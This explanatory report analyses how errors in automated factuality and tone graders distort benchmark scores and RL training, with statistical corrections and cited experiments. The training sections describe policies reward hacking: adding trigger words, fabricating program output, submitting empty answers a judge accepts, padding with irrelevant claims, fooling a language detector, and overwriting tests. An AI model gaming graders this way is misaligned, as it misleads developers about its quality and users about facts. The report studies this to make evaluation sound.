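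The correlation is also weak evidence of accuracy on single replies, because opposite errors can cancel out in each system's average. The reward applies to one reply at a time, so a classifier could rank six systems correctly and still give the wrong reward to many replies.

Even average classifier scores can differ from people's judgments. Fusion and Polite-RL had the same classifier score, 0.12 above the base chatbot. But people rated Polite-RL 0.39 points above the base chatbot and Fusion only 0.12 points above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Retrieval is the clearest example of why a classifier shouldn't be used to evaluate a system it helped build. Retrieval could only choose replies that the classifier had scored at least 0.8, so its average had to be at least 0.8, whatever people thought of the replies. It scored well above label fine-tuning, although people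 rated it slightly lower.

The human ratings show that Polite-RL became more polite, so training on the classifier's reward worked in this case. The classifier's score could not have shown this, because it would also have risen if the chatbot had learned to write replies that the classifier wrongly scores as polite. Niu and Bansal also tried a version of the reward that favoured a reply only if it scored higher than the chatbot's default reply. They preferred the original version and suspected that the alternative leads to a few generic, very polite replies. The classifier would presumably have given those high scores.

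People and the classifier both rated Generic-10 the most polite, but people rated it lowest for conversation quality. Its ten phrases included "thanks." and "no problem.", which are polite but rarely answer the question.

### A courteous reply that is false

Suppose an airline gives refunds to the customer's original card until 24 hours before departure. Three hours before a flight, a customer asks whether a refund is still possible. The tone scores for these two replies are invented.

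| Reply | Tone | Share of claims supported | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you so much for getting in touch, and I'm sorry your plans have changed. You can still get a refund, and we'll send it to your original card." | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "No. Refunds closed 24 hours before departure." | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tone score of 0.96 may be correct, because the reply is courteous. The classifier doesn't receive the refund rules, so it would probably give a similar score if the reply said "You can no longer get a refund". A developer who used the tone score to judge factuality would prefer the reply that misinforms the customer.

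The false reply still wins if the two scores are averaged, partly because its true but useless statement about the card raises its factuality score. Without that statement, its average would have been 0.48 and the curt, true reply would have won. Giving tone a weight below about 40% would also reverse the order here, but other replies would need a different weight. Multiplying the scores gives the false reply a larger lead, 0.48 to 0.20.

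A better method is to reject any reply with an unsupported claim and use tone only to choose among the rest. The curt reply would then rank above the false one but below a courteous reply that gave the correct rule. This method depends on the factuality grader, which would wrongly reject some good replies.

Averaging factuality and tone scores can also hide a decline in a model's factuality. If an update lowers the factuality score from 0.80 to 0.75 and raises the tone score from 0.60 to 0.75, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Reporting the two scores separately would show that the model has become politer and less accurate. Asking people which reply they prefer overall may not solve the problem. Zhao and Hawkins's evaluators preferred models' replies to people's in 66% of comparisons, and the researchers suspect that some evaluators ignored the speaker's stated opinion and goal and picked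 whichever reply sounded nicer.

Tone and content are also hard to change separately. In the 2013 ratings, requests that stressed facts scored low on politeness, so a reply that plainly corrects a customer's mistake may score lower on tone. Softening a message can remove its content. In Li and colleagues' study, both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only 1 of 13 hinting rewrites, although they often disagreed about meaning. One rewrite replaced an accusation against a named player with "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Even a small hedge changes the claim, since "you may not be able to get a refund" leaves open a possibility that the airline's rules exclude. A developer who rewrites replies to improve tone therefore needs to recheck their factuality.

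## How grader errors change evaluation results

False acceptances raise a model's benchmark score and false rejections lower it, so the two partly cancel out. The net error depends on the grader's error rates and on how good the graded model is.

### From error rates to a score

Let θ be the true share of good outputs and p the share that the grader accepts. The grader accepts good outputs at its true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at its false-positive rate (FPR), so

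p = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + J × θ

because J = TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, J is 0.6. If sources support 80% of system A's claims, A measures 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 78%. If they support 75% of system B's claims, B measures 75%.

B's score is correct only because the grader's errors happen to cancel out. Out of 1,000 claims by B, the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the 750 supported ones and wrongly accepts 30% of the 250 unsupported ones, making 75 errors of each kind. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two rates to show that such a grader overrates every system whose true score is below 75% and underrates every system above it. For other graders, the crossover is at FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FNR = 1 − TPR is the false-rejection rate.

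A perfect system would score only 90% with this grader, and a system with no supported claims would still score 30%. The grader also shrinks the five-point difference between A and B to three points.

The ranking of the two systems stays correct as long as J is positive and the same error rates apply to both. But suppose B starts to copy more wording from its sources, which makes its unsupported claims harder to catch. If the FPR on B's claims rises to 0.5, J falls to 0.4 and B's measured score becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 80%.

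| | System A | System B | System B, copying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of supported claims | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Measured score | 78% | 75% | 80% |

B now leads by two points although it is no more accurate than before. Any false positive rate above 0.42 on B's claims would have put it ahead.

Grading more claims doesn't correct the bias that arises when a grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose two systems each get 75% of their claims right, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct claims from both. If its false positive rate is 0.3 on one system and 0.5 on the other, their measured scores are 75% and 80%. With 1,000 claims each, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which most researchers would take as strong evidence of a difference. With 10,000 claims each, the evidence would look overwhelming, even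 though the systems are equally accurate.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. Researchers often justify such tests by reporting high agreement between the judge and human raters. But for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because a precise judge adds little random noise, which makes a small bias easier to detect. An agreement figure that pools all the systems can also hide that the judge is more lenient with one of them.

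### When every claim has to pass

Some evaluations count a response as good only if its source supports every claim in it. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it passes a response with five claims, all supported, with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. It therefore wrongly rejects about 41% of such responses.

Grader errors on individual claims can make a good system look much worse when a response passes only if the grader accepts every claim. Suppose a system writes five claims per response and each is supported with probability 0.95, independently of the others. About 77% of its responses are then fully supported. A grader that accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones accepts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 87% of the claims, so it passes 0.87⁵ = 50% of the responses. It understates the share of supported claims by 8 points and the share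 of fully supported responses by about 28.

The effect is smaller if false rejections cluster. For example, a grader might reject every claim in the 10% of responses that paraphrase their sources heavily, and accept every supported claim in the rest. It would still reject 10% of supported claims but would pass 90% of fully supported responses. Real graders are probably somewhere between these two cases.

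### What happened to real scores

Godbole and Jia compared graders' scores with human labels for whole systems. On the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo was too lenient and MiniCheck-RoBERTa too strict, although they had equal balanced accuracy. The table shows how often each grader found errors in summaries from the six systems.

| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
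| Unsupported claims, average of six systems | 19.5% | 11.2% | 32.3% |
| Unsupported claims, lowest of the six | 18.6% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim, lowest of the six | 37.5% | 19.2% | 58.7% |

The second row shows the room for improvement, which Godbole and Jia define as the error rate of the best system. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was 12.3 points too low, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 11.2 points too high. A benchmark developer might therefore decide that the task was nearly solved if they used GPT-4-turbo, or that much work remained if they used MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

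For whole summaries, the two errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. In the system with the largest gap, annotators found an unsupported claim in 49.0% of summaries. GPT-4-turbo found one in 19.2%, which was 29.8 points too low, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa found one in 78.8%, which was too high by the same amount.

Godbole and Jia also checked which pairs of systems differed significantly, first by the human labels and then by each grader. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%. In these cases the grader either missed a significant difference or found one that the human labels did not show. No grader reversed a significant difference.

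On the interview summaries, the human labels showed no significant difference within any of the 15 pairs of systems, but GPT-4-turbo found significant differences in five. These are probably the five pairs that include the system it scored at 6.3%, whose labelled error rate of 19.2% was close to the other systems' rates. On a set of meeting summaries, the graders mostly missed differences instead. The human labels showed five significant differences, of which GPT-4-turbo found two and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found none.

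The lack of reversals is only mildly reassuring. Most of the systems were similar and had few labelled claims, so there were few significant differences to reverse. A program that gave every system the same score would have made no errors on the interview summaries. Graders did get rankings wrong when significance was ignored. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B put four of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on two datasets.

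The errors also varied with the system being graded. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and by 0.8 points for large ones. The large models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which come from the same company as the grader, so model size may not explain the difference.

### Tuning the threshold

The first correction tunes the grader's threshold on human-labelled claims so that the grader accepts as many of them as the annotators did.

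On 1,000 labelled claims from system A, the grader wrongly accepts 60 and wrongly rejects 80, so A's measured score is two points too low. If a slightly lower threshold raises the TPR to 0.92 and the FPR to 0.32, the grader makes 64 errors of each kind, and A's measured score is the correct 80%.

The grader is no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, since J is still 0.6. Its errors cancel out only when 80% of a system's claims are supported, as A's are. At the new threshold, system B (before it started copying) scores 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 77%, two points too high.

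### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

The second correction solves the formula for θ:

θ = (p − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80% for system A and (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 75% for system B. Both estimates are correct, even though the two systems have different shares of supported claims. The developer can therefore measure the grader's two error rates once and reuse them, as long as they stay the same.

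The error rates are estimates, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in them. If only two of the labelled claims are unsupported, the estimated FPR can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With a TPR of 0.9, A's corrected score would then be 87%, 70% or an impossible 220%.

Godbole and Jia compared a correction of this type, which they call adjusted counts, with their tuning of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold. For four kinds of text, they calibrated on each system in turn and tested on the other five. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of unsupported claims.

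| Text | No correction | Adjusted counts | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Long answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Text written from data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Adjusted counts made the estimates worse in three of the four cases. They did worst when the labels came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the fewest unsupported claims and so gave little information about the false positive rate. With those labels, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points. Tuning the threshold reduced the error in all four cases, probably because it depends only on the balance between the two kinds of error, not on a separate estimate of each.

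A confidence interval would have shown that these corrected scores were unreliable. Lee and colleagues calculate one from the approximate variance of the estimate:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

n is the number of outputs judged only by the grader, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of outputs that humans labelled bad and good. The first term shrinks as the grader checks more outputs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3, 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labelled ones, the 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of θ.

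### Prediction-powered inference

The third correction uses the grader's average error instead of estimating the two error rates separately. The developer labels a random sample of a system's outputs, finds the grader's average error on that sample, and subtracts it from the grader's score on the remaining outputs. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023.

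Suppose annotators label 200 claims from system A and 200 from the version of system B that copies more, and both samples match the true rates exactly.

| | System A | System B, copying more |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the annotators accept | 160 | 150 |
| Supported claims the grader rejects | 16 | 15 |
| Unsupported claims the grader accepts | 12 | 25 |
| Claims the grader accepts | 156 | 160 |
| Grader's average error | −2 points | +5 points |
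| Corrected score | 78 + 2 = 80% | 80 − 5 = 75% |

PPI restores the right order because it uses labels from both systems. It also works with ratings and other numeric scores, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate needs categories such as "supported" and "unsupported".

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for luck in the sample:

θ = (share the annotators accept) + λ × (grader's score on the unlabelled outputs − its score on the labelled ones)

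For example, the grader might accept 78% of A's unlabelled claims but only 74% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample would then probably be a little worse than A's claims overall, so PPI++ raises the annotators' figure by the 4-point difference multiplied by a weight λ. This weight depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict the human labels. With λ = 0 the grader has no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. For system A, with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled claims, the best λ is about 0.47, so the adjustment would be 1.9 points.

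### Which correction is most precise?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each estimate and prove that, in large samples, ordinary PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as either, and no other well-behaved estimate based on the same yes-or-no data can beat it in large samples. Their formulas give these approximate 95% intervals for system A, with 1,000 graded claims and another 200 chosen at random for labelling:

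| Method | Centre of the interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | 78% | ± 2.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 80% | ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% | ± 8.9 points |
| PPI | 80% | ± 5.8 points |
| PPI++ | 80% | ± 4.7 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value, and collecting more verdicts would only narrow it further. Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse here than averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the grader. Only PPI++ uses the 1,000 verdicts to improve on that average.

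Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the Rogan-Gladen estimate would beat human labels alone. If the grader recognises good and bad outputs equally well, the condition requires a J of at least 0.71, and even then it holds only for systems scoring near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

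Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals had these average widths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- PPI++: 0.27 to 0.30
- PPI: 0.35 to 0.44
- Rogan-Gladen: 0.76 to 0.96

An interval 0.76 wide gives almost no information about a win rate. Even the PPI++ intervals are disappointing, because a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.25 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, apparently too low to reduce the number of human labels needed in a sample this small.

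The one advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is that it can remain correct when the share of good outputs differs between the labelled data and the test data. Such differences can arise because developers often collect labels once and then grade new batches or models. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fixing the true share at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, with constant error rates. PPI became biased and Rogan-Gladen did not. In the worked case, correcting B's original score of 75% with A's average error of −2 points gives 77%, while Rogan-Gladen with A's error rates gives the correct 75%.

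### Reusing one system's labels for another

That advantage disappears if the error rates also change. The table shows the results when a developer calibrates each correction on system A and then applies it to system B. For the tuned threshold, copying again raises B's false positive rate by 0.2.

| Correction, calibrated on A | A (true score 80%) | B, same error rates (75%) | B, copying more (75%) |
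|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Tuned threshold | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% | 75% | 83.3% |
| PPI | 80% | 77% | 82% |

In every row, the copying version of B ranks ahead of A. Rogan-Gladen has the largest error here because of its formula. When two systems share the same estimated error rates, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. If J is positive, the correction can't change which system leads, and if the raw score puts the wrong system ahead, dividing by J increases that system's lead. PPI with a shared average error leaves the raw difference unchanged.

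Fiedler found this failure in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%, and Qwen's was 71.8%. But a second judge, Mistral Large, rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected Gemma 3's score with error rates measured on Qwen's answers, Gemma 3's estimated accuracy fell to 24%.

The table gives the estimated difference for biology and mathematics in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means Gemma 3 is better.

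| Method | Labels from | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (+0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen | both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | both models | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

The shared Rogan-Gladen estimate is wrong in both subjects, and its intervals are too narrow to reflect the error. Using labels from both models corrects this false precision, but makes the biology interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ does much better with the same labels, although it overestimates Gemma 3's lead in biology and its interval misses the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is poor, so the overestimate may have occurred because Gemma 3 did unusually well on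 those questions.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This gives a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, so it gave no clear warning, even though the shared correction produced a false lead. When two models are nearly equal, a difference in J too small to detect can still produce a false lead.

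A comparison of raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 3 at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, more than twice their true accuracies of 33.4% and 30.8%. Because the two errors were almost equal, the gap between the raw scores (2.5 points) nearly matched the true gap (2.6 points). Anyone who checked only that gap would have concluded that the judge worked well.

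### The cost of a sound comparison

The safest design is to label outputs from every system in the comparison. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to the difference between two systems. Annotators and the grader score both systems' outputs for the same inputs, and the correction uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each input. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the grader is. With many unlabelled inputs, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40%.

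For estimates of a single system's score, the saving depends in the same way on the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. This squared correlation is 0.34 for system A and 0.19 for the copying version of B. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. His software does not report any statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

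By that rule, the grader in the worked case would be a doubtful choice for A and a bad one for B. A developer who used it anyway, estimating the two systems' scores separately with PPI++, would need about 400 human labels per system to estimate the difference between the scores with a 95% margin of error of five points, the size of the true difference. That is the requirement even with unlimited grader verdicts. Without the grader, the developer would need about 530 labels per system. Scoring both systems on the same inputs could reduce both numbers, but a developer with only 50 labels per system has no sound basis for saying which is better.

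## How grader errors change training

When a grader's verdicts serve as rewards, each mistake makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat an output that should have failed or less likely to repeat one that should have passed. The grader then judges outputs from the updated policy, so some errors become more common as training continues.

### From verdicts to updates

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model being trained generates several answers to each question. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

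Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the grader is perfect. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Now suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct. The average reward is then 0.45. Correct answers have an average advantage of +0.45 and wrong ones −0.15, which is 0.6 times what the perfect grader gave them. This factor is J. If c is the share of correct answers, the average reward is FPR + J × c, so

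advantage of a correct answer = TPR − (FPR + J × c) = J × (1 − c)

advantage of a wrong answer = FPR − (FPR + J × c) = −J × c

Random errors therefore shrink the learning signal without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. At J = 0 there is no signal, and a negative J trains the policy towards wrong answers. Most versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

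*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this into a theory of training and tests it on Python coding tasks. The theory predicts that random errors affect how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up, provided that J is above 0. In an experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones earned 0, which made J 0.2 overall. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. With half of the questions flipped, J was 0 and there was no learning.

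### Errors the policy can learn to produce

An exploitable error is a false acceptance that depends on a feature of the output the policy can learn to produce. Suppose the same grader also accepts every answer written in a certain style, even though answers in that style are always wrong. At first, 1% of the policy's answers use this style. The table uses a simple model in which each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage.

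| | Start | Time 6 | Time 30 | Time 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25% | 87% | 55% | 6% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 74% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong answers in the style | 1% | 6% | 45% | 94% |
| Average reward | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| J | 0.59 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The style always earns 1, while correct answers earn 0.9 on average. Accuracy still rises at first, because correct answers are common and earn much more than ordinary wrong ones. Once the ordinary wrong answers are gone, the style replaces the correct ones. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the problem. Testing the grader before training would not help much either, because the style lowers the initial J only from 0.60 to 0.59.

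If the policy could also use the style in correct answers, every answer in the style would get a reward of 1, right or wrong. Once the policy always used the style, all the advantages would be 0 and accuracy would stop improving. If the policy never used the style, training could not reinforce it.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced these outcomes on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to solve problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect grader. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

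| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
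| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger was "python", the policy added the word along with text that looked like a program, made up the program's output and gave that output as its answer. When the trigger was "Certainly", it started with the word and then mostly calculated as usual. Because the word alone earned the full reward, calculating more accurately earned nothing extra, and the policy stopped improving early.

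Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what else comes with the trigger. They took the answers that contained a given phrase before training and computed their average advantage under a perfect grader, which they call the conditional advantage. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial share of answers with it | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
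|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding the first two phrases led to a plateau because they are part of normal calculations. "Reason step by" came from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also a bad sign but rarer, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

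A grader with fewer errors at the start of training can do more damage. When the grader accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, results were worse than when it accepted both, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range presumably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. How often the grader accepts a wrong answer also matters. When it rewarded wrong answers with the trigger "python" only half of the time, training went nearly as well as with a perfect grader. This fits the simple model, since those answers then earned 0.5 on average and correct ones earned 1.

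These errors are artificial and the task is narrow, but the pattern was the same in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

Policies also learn to exploit errors in real graders. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 training runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, researchers rewarded whole solutions using a grader designed to score individual reasoning steps, and a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Such collapses depend on the policy as well as the grader. When researchers gave eight models a task that allowed the models to overwrite the tests, only two learned to do it.

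Other false acceptances stay harmless because they share no pattern that a policy could learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that training a model to write programs against weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. False acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but a bug that passes one task's tests probably doesn't help with the next task.

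### What false rejections cost

False rejections usually slow learning rather than teach the policy something wrong. The policy can also learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, although later than usual. If a grader rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing from those questions.

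Grader errors that only slow learning still lower the final score if training stops before the policy catches up. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected half of the correct answers at random, OLMo ended 13.5 points lower, but Qwen lost only 1.5. Errors in real checkers also lower scores. Xu and colleagues' policy averaged 51.8% with a rule checker and 54.5% when a small model corrected the checker's false rejections.

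More training does not always make up for random grader errors. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward's effect by the factor J but leave the penalty unchanged, so the policy stays closer to the original model.

It is unclear whether random false acceptances are worse than random false rejections. In the experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, with J at 0.3 in both cases, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise. Qwen's results in the arithmetic task also suggest that false acceptances are worse, but OLMo's suggest the opposite.

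### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how much noise harms training. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of the groups left the best score within two points of the score from training without noise. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, found that scores fell steadily further as the share of wrong reference answers rose, from a drop of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

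Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by the kind of error each study introduced. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. With a replaced reference, the grader rejects the correct answer and rewards a mistake that the policy already tends to make, so training reinforces it. The rewarded mistake differs from question to question, so the policy can't turn it into a general trick. That may be why accuracy falls gradually instead of collapsing.

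The two titles also exaggerate the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers, rather than whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A developer could reasonably consider that result good enough or a serious loss, depending on what a better grader would cost.

How much noise training can tolerate also depends on the model. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all references were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalised poorly. *Mirage or Method?*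 (2025) attributes this tolerance to how well the model could already do the task.

Some of the gains from training with noisy rewards may have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a good score on MATH-500 after noisy training is weak evidence that the grader was good enough.

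The evidence on how grader errors change training is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most use mathematics problems, few use models with more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results rest on a single run. Results from several kinds of grader support the distinction between random and exploitable errors, but the percentages probably won't carry over to other models or tasks.

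### Rewarding factuality

Rewards for factuality are harder to get right, because there is usually no single answer to compare with. An early approach, from *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit et al., 2023), rewarded a summary when a classifier judged that the article entailed it. Human raters found the resulting summaries more faithful. The researchers also looked for side effects, since a policy can earn this reward by saying less or by copying more of the article. Copying would also make the remaining errors harder for the classifier to catch.

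Later methods base the reward on the claims in a long answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, introduced FactGRPO, which uses VeriScore to count the claims (T) and the supported claims (S). The main part of its reward is S / (1 + T). An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. If the policy adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 18/21, or 0.86, although the answer is twice as long and no more useful.

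In general, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being accepted is higher than the current S / (1 + T). Obvious facts unrelated to the question almost always meet this condition. The full reward includes a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1 in the released configuration. The shorter answer would therefore earn at most 0.83, which is still less than the padded answer earns with no credit for relevance.

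Amatya and colleagues found such answers from a model trained with this reward but without the relevance term. When they asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the main part of the reward.

This shows that padding raises the reward, but not that training increased padding. Based on Amatya and colleagues' automatic relevance labels, the untrained model wrote an average of 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the model trained with the full reward wrote 1.1. On the other long-answer prompts, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. The model may not have trained long enough to exploit the reward.

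A binary reward that gives an answer 1 if retrieved evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise would remove the incentive to pad, because extra claims could lose the reward but never raise it. But if the grader wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims at random, a fully supported answer with five claims passes 59% of the time, and one with twenty passes 12% of the time. The policy would therefore learn to write short answers. Rejecting only answers that the evidence contradicts would penalize long answers less, but it would let through most invented details.

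### Five factuality methods retrained

FactGRPO is one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained on the same model. The table shows what each method rewards and its VeriScore results on biographies.

| Method | What earns a reward or preference | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | a larger share of supported claims | 23.5 | 33.8% |
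| FactAlign | an F1@100 above the model's own average | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | a correct short answer, or a refusal instead of a wrong one | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | S / (1 + T), plus a little for relevance | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | a short answer that matches the reference, or a suitable refusal | 0.6 | 37.4% |

No method gave a substantial improvement. FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies rose by a statistically significant but small 0.017 once irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH's high share of supported claims comes from biographies that average three words.

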